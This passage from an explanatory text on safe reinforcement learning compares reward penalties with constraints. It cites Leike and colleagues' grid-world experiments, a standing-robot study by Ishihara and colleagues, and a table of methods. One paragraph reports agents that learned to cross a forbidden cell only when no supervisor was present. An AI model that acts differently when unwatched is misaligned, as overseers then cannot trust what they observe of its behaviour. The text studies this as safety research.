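These objections differ in scope. The cosine example and the missed trade-offs described by Vamplew and colleagues apply only to fixed weighted sums. The monitoring problem and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* show that no reward defined on the same states and actions would work, though adding memory may help. The coin toss shows that no reward of any kind would work. A designer who rejects a penalty because of the first two objections still hasn't shown that a better reward would fail.

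### A hazard nobody wrote down

Both approaches fail if the designer overlooks a hazard. Leike and colleagues demonstrated this for rewards in 2017 by scoring agents with a performance function hidden from them. In one grid, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The quickest path pushes the box into a corner, from which the agent can never retrieve it. The performance function subtracts 10 points for this, but the reward does not. The two agents they trained, A2C and Rainbow, learned to earn a high reward and ignored whether they could move the box back. A constraint would have helped only if the designer had anticipated the problem with the box.

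In another grid, the agent loses 30 points for crossing a certain cell, but only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the runs. Both agents learned to cross the cell when the supervisor was absent. A constrained agent could do the same and still meet its limit if its cost signal worked only under supervision.

Leike and colleagues argue that such omissions deserve higher priority than problems that merely make the reward harder to earn, because an agent has an incentive to overcome those problems but none to correct a faulty reward. One remedy they discuss is a general penalty for changing the environment from what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. This does not require a list of hazards, but after finishing its task, the agent might undo the useful result to restore the original situation.

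The safe-exploration task of Leike and colleagues has no hidden hazard. A robot has to cross an island without entering the water, which would break it and end the run. The environment also outputs the distance to the nearest water, which the robot is supposed to keep above zero even while it learns. Both agents learned to reach the goal, but each entered the water more than 100 times. Neither algorithm could use the distance signal. Leike and colleagues did not train a constrained agent, so the result shows only that a safety signal does not help if the algorithm does not use it. Mani and colleagues' agent received a similar distance as part of its state and learned to use it.

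### Evidence from larger systems

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) provide evidence from outside simulation in *Constraints as Rewards*. They trained a Sony robot with six telescopic legs to stand up from arbitrary positions. They set the reward to zero and described the whole task with constraints, whose multipliers were adjusted automatically during training. The joints had to finish within 0.001 radians or metres of their targets. The robot also had to finish level, without falling over, touching the floor with its body or swinging its legs faster than 2 radians per second.

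For comparison, Ishihara and colleagues designed five conventional reward functions. In simulation, none produced a policy that reached the upright position, but a policy trained with only the final-position and falling constraints did. All five reward functions used the same penalty of 1 for falling over, so a better-tuned reward might have worked, which Ishihara and colleagues do not deny.

The choice of algorithm mattered too. With the same constraints, two other constrained methods failed to learn the task, and a third learned it more slowly. A designer who had tried only one of the failed methods might have blamed the constraints for the failure.

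Adding constraints did not improve every measure. The table shows averages over ten simulated runs:

| Constraints | Runs' rate of body contact | Fastest leg swing (radians per second) | Final sideways tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final position and falling | 0.5% | 3.0 | 3.9° |
| The same, plus body contact | 0.1% | 8.9 | 6.9° |
| All five | 0.6% | 1.7 | 0.06° |

The constraint on body contact reduced contact but made the legs swing much faster. With all five constraints, the average swing was within its limit, but the body still touched the floor occasionally, despite a limit of zero. Without further training, the policy then worked on the real robot from all 19 starting positions the researchers tried. They expect the approach to suit tasks with clear targets better than tasks such as walking as fast as possible, which still need a reward.

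Ramirez and colleagues list safety thresholds for language models among the large-scale uses of multiplier methods. They warn that a model trained with a fixed penalty may produce a few unsafe answers in exchange for being slightly more helpful, even if the requirement was to produce none. This is an illustration, not an experimental result. For a limit of exactly zero, a large enough penalty could in principle also work, as it does in the two-route example.

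Benchmarks do not clearly favour either penalties or constraints. In Safety Gym, the learned Minmax penalty failed less often than constrained methods with a limit of zero, and in Reacher, a penalty on a recorded budget kept costs lower than multiplier methods did. However, both penalties were chosen or applied more carefully than the fixed weighted sums that Ramirez and colleagues criticise.

### Comparing the methods

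Ramirez and colleagues suggest that a designer first decide whether something is a preference or a requirement. Preferences can go into the reward. If the problem's structure allows a requirement to be enforced directly, they recommend doing so, and otherwise using a multiplier method for large neural networks. Budgets and shields that remove actions enforce requirements directly. A designer can combine several of the methods below, for example by training an agent behind a shield and checking the result afterwards.

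| Method | What it guarantees | What the designer must know | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | No particular failure rate, unless the penalty is above a proven bound | How much reward to subtract; for a proven bound, also the range of rewards, the length of runs and how strongly the choice of policy affects safety | Repeated training runs, failures during training, and slow learning if the penalty is very large |
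| Limit on expected cost | An average cost within the limit, if training converges; single runs can exceed it | The limit and a way to measure the cost | Violations during training, possible oscillation, and sometimes a policy that acts at random |
| Budget for every run | No run over budget, if the agent cannot take actions that might overspend | The most that each action can use | A larger state, and the loss of useful routes because of very unlikely events |
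| Shield | A limit on risk from the first training run, if the shield tracks risk over the whole run | A model of the dangers, with probabilities unless the shield rules out all risk | Building and solving the model, slower learning in some tasks, and an agent that may depend on the shield |
| Check after training | The exact probability that this policy meets the requirement in the model | A complete model with probabilities | Computing time and memory, and a new training run or repair if the policy fails |
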